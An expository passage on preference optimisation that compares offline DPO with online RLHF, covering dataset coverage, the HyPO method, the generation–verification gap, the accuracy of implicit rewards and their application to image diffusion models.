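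Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is essential. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why such sampling helps, since the labels come from a model trained on the old comparisons. They tested whether extra examples make the optimisation easier even if they contain nothing new. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely changed the win rate. The policy may well need fresh outputs to benefit from the scorer, but the scorer must also have learned something that DPO failed to extract from the same comparisons.

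### Outputs the comparisons don't cover

The DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly control how likely other responses become. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and A beats B in the only comparison. A policy that writes A 10% of the time, B never and C 90% of the time has the lowest possible DPO loss, because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed.

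RLHF can't produce this policy because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own outputs, and giving C any probability would make the penalty infinite. The problem is milder in practice because a real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, but DPO can still shift probability to responses that nobody has judged.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this into a general result about coverage. They measure it by the largest value of

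π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

over all prompts and responses. DPO's guarantee needs a limit on this ratio for every possible policy. RLHF needs one only for policies fairly close to the reference model, because its penalty keeps the policy there. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy can't exceed 2R / β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the limit is 20.

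This suggests a remedy that needs no scorer. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, trains on the comparisons with the DPO loss. It also has the policy write new responses, which no person or model labels, and uses them only to calculate the KL penalty. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69.

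So a developer can get part of the benefit of online training without a reward model. But HyPO still did worse than published PPO results, and the online and offline runs in Swamy and colleagues' experiment differed even though both used the same form of regularisation. Poor coverage explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### Is judging easier than generating?

Swamy and colleagues prefer another explanation, the generation–verification gap. In their maze example, you can recognise a good path by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk one you need to know the right direction at every square. Likewise, the rule for telling a good summary from a bad one may be simpler than the rule for writing a good one.

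A reward model can then learn the simple rule from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are best under some simple rule. DPO has to search all policies, and its implicit reward doesn't narrow the search. That reward is computed by adding up the policy's log-probabilities word by word, so fitting it means fitting the policy itself.

If this is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases:

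- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, generating is hardly harder than judging. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most.
- **ROUGE-L as the true reward.** A perfect judge would have to know the human-written reference summary for every post, and could then simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement.

The first result also fits the coverage explanation, since a dataset can cover a far larger share of possible two-word summaries than of longer ones. The second is harder to explain that way because its summaries were the usual length. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of N summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports the idea that judging summaries is fairly simple.

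The explanation also implies that the gap should close once there are enough comparisons for the policy to learn everything directly from them. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this as they increased the data to the full dataset. They think that learning to write good summaries directly would take far more comparisons than the dataset contains.

### The implicit reward and the wording of a response

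A policy trained with DPO can itself score responses through its implicit reward. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the implicit reward predicted people's choices less accurately than a separate reward model trained from the same starting point. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause by training explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons with the same loss. They used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested how often each type of reward model chose the better response.

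| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar responses | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

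An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each token, and training can raise the probability of one phrasing while lowering that of another with the same meaning. In a deliberately simple test, the models learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of model got all the original wordings right. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still always right, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time.

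Razin and colleagues dispute the claim that implicit rewards are less accurate because generating answers is hard. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. On new networks, the implicit reward identified the correct cycle 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward did so 98.0% of the time, yet the policy that supplied the implicit reward never generated a correct cycle.

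They also prove that, in general, an implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every wrong one without making correct responses more than exp(δ / β) times as likely as under the reference model. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 148. If the reference model gets a problem right once in a billion attempts, the new policy may still succeed only about once in seven million, even though its implicit reward ranks every correct response above every wrong one.

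This weakens one part of Swamy and colleagues' argument, that the implicit reward is less accurate because it has to learn to generate. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves open whether RLHF produces better policies because judging is easier than generating. Accuracy is also a poor guide to a policy's quality. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies ranked the original pairs correctly 60% to 70% of the time and online policies slightly less than half the time, yet the online policies wrote better responses.

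The explicit models also produced wider gaps between the scores of different responses, which should speed up reinforcement learning. But the implicit reward was clearly better when the models trained on chat scored mathematics and code. A developer who reuses a separate scorer for a new subject therefore can't count on it to generalise better than the implicit reward.

### What carries over to image generators

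All the experiments above used language models. The coverage argument should apply to diffusion models too, because Diffusion-DPO's loss also depends only on the pictures in the dataset. Fu and colleagues saw something similar when the loss fell while the policy got worse at restoring both pictures of a pair. The findings about wording have no obvious counterpart, since a diffusion model doesn't choose among tokens. Judging pictures may well be easier than generating them, since people who can't draw a good hand can still spot a deformed one, but this is only an intuition.

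The closest to a direct test on images is Yang and colleagues' comparison of D3PO with DDPO. In that comparison, D3PO was in effect online DPO with an existing scorer. D3PO did nearly as well as DDPO, which agrees with the results for iterative DPO on language models. But the experiment had no offline version, so we can't tell from it how much the newly generated images contributed.

A cleaner test would be fairly easy to run, because PickScore and Diffusion-DPO were both trained on versions of Pick-a-Pic. A developer could train one copy of a generator on the human comparisons and a second copy on new pictures that it generates and PickScore ranks, using the same loss and number of steps for both. Lu and colleagues relabelled Pick-a-Pic with PickScore but kept the old pictures, so their work doesn't test this. To make the test fair, PickScore would have to learn from exactly the same comparisons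 as the first copy, and people would have to judge the two copies' pictures.
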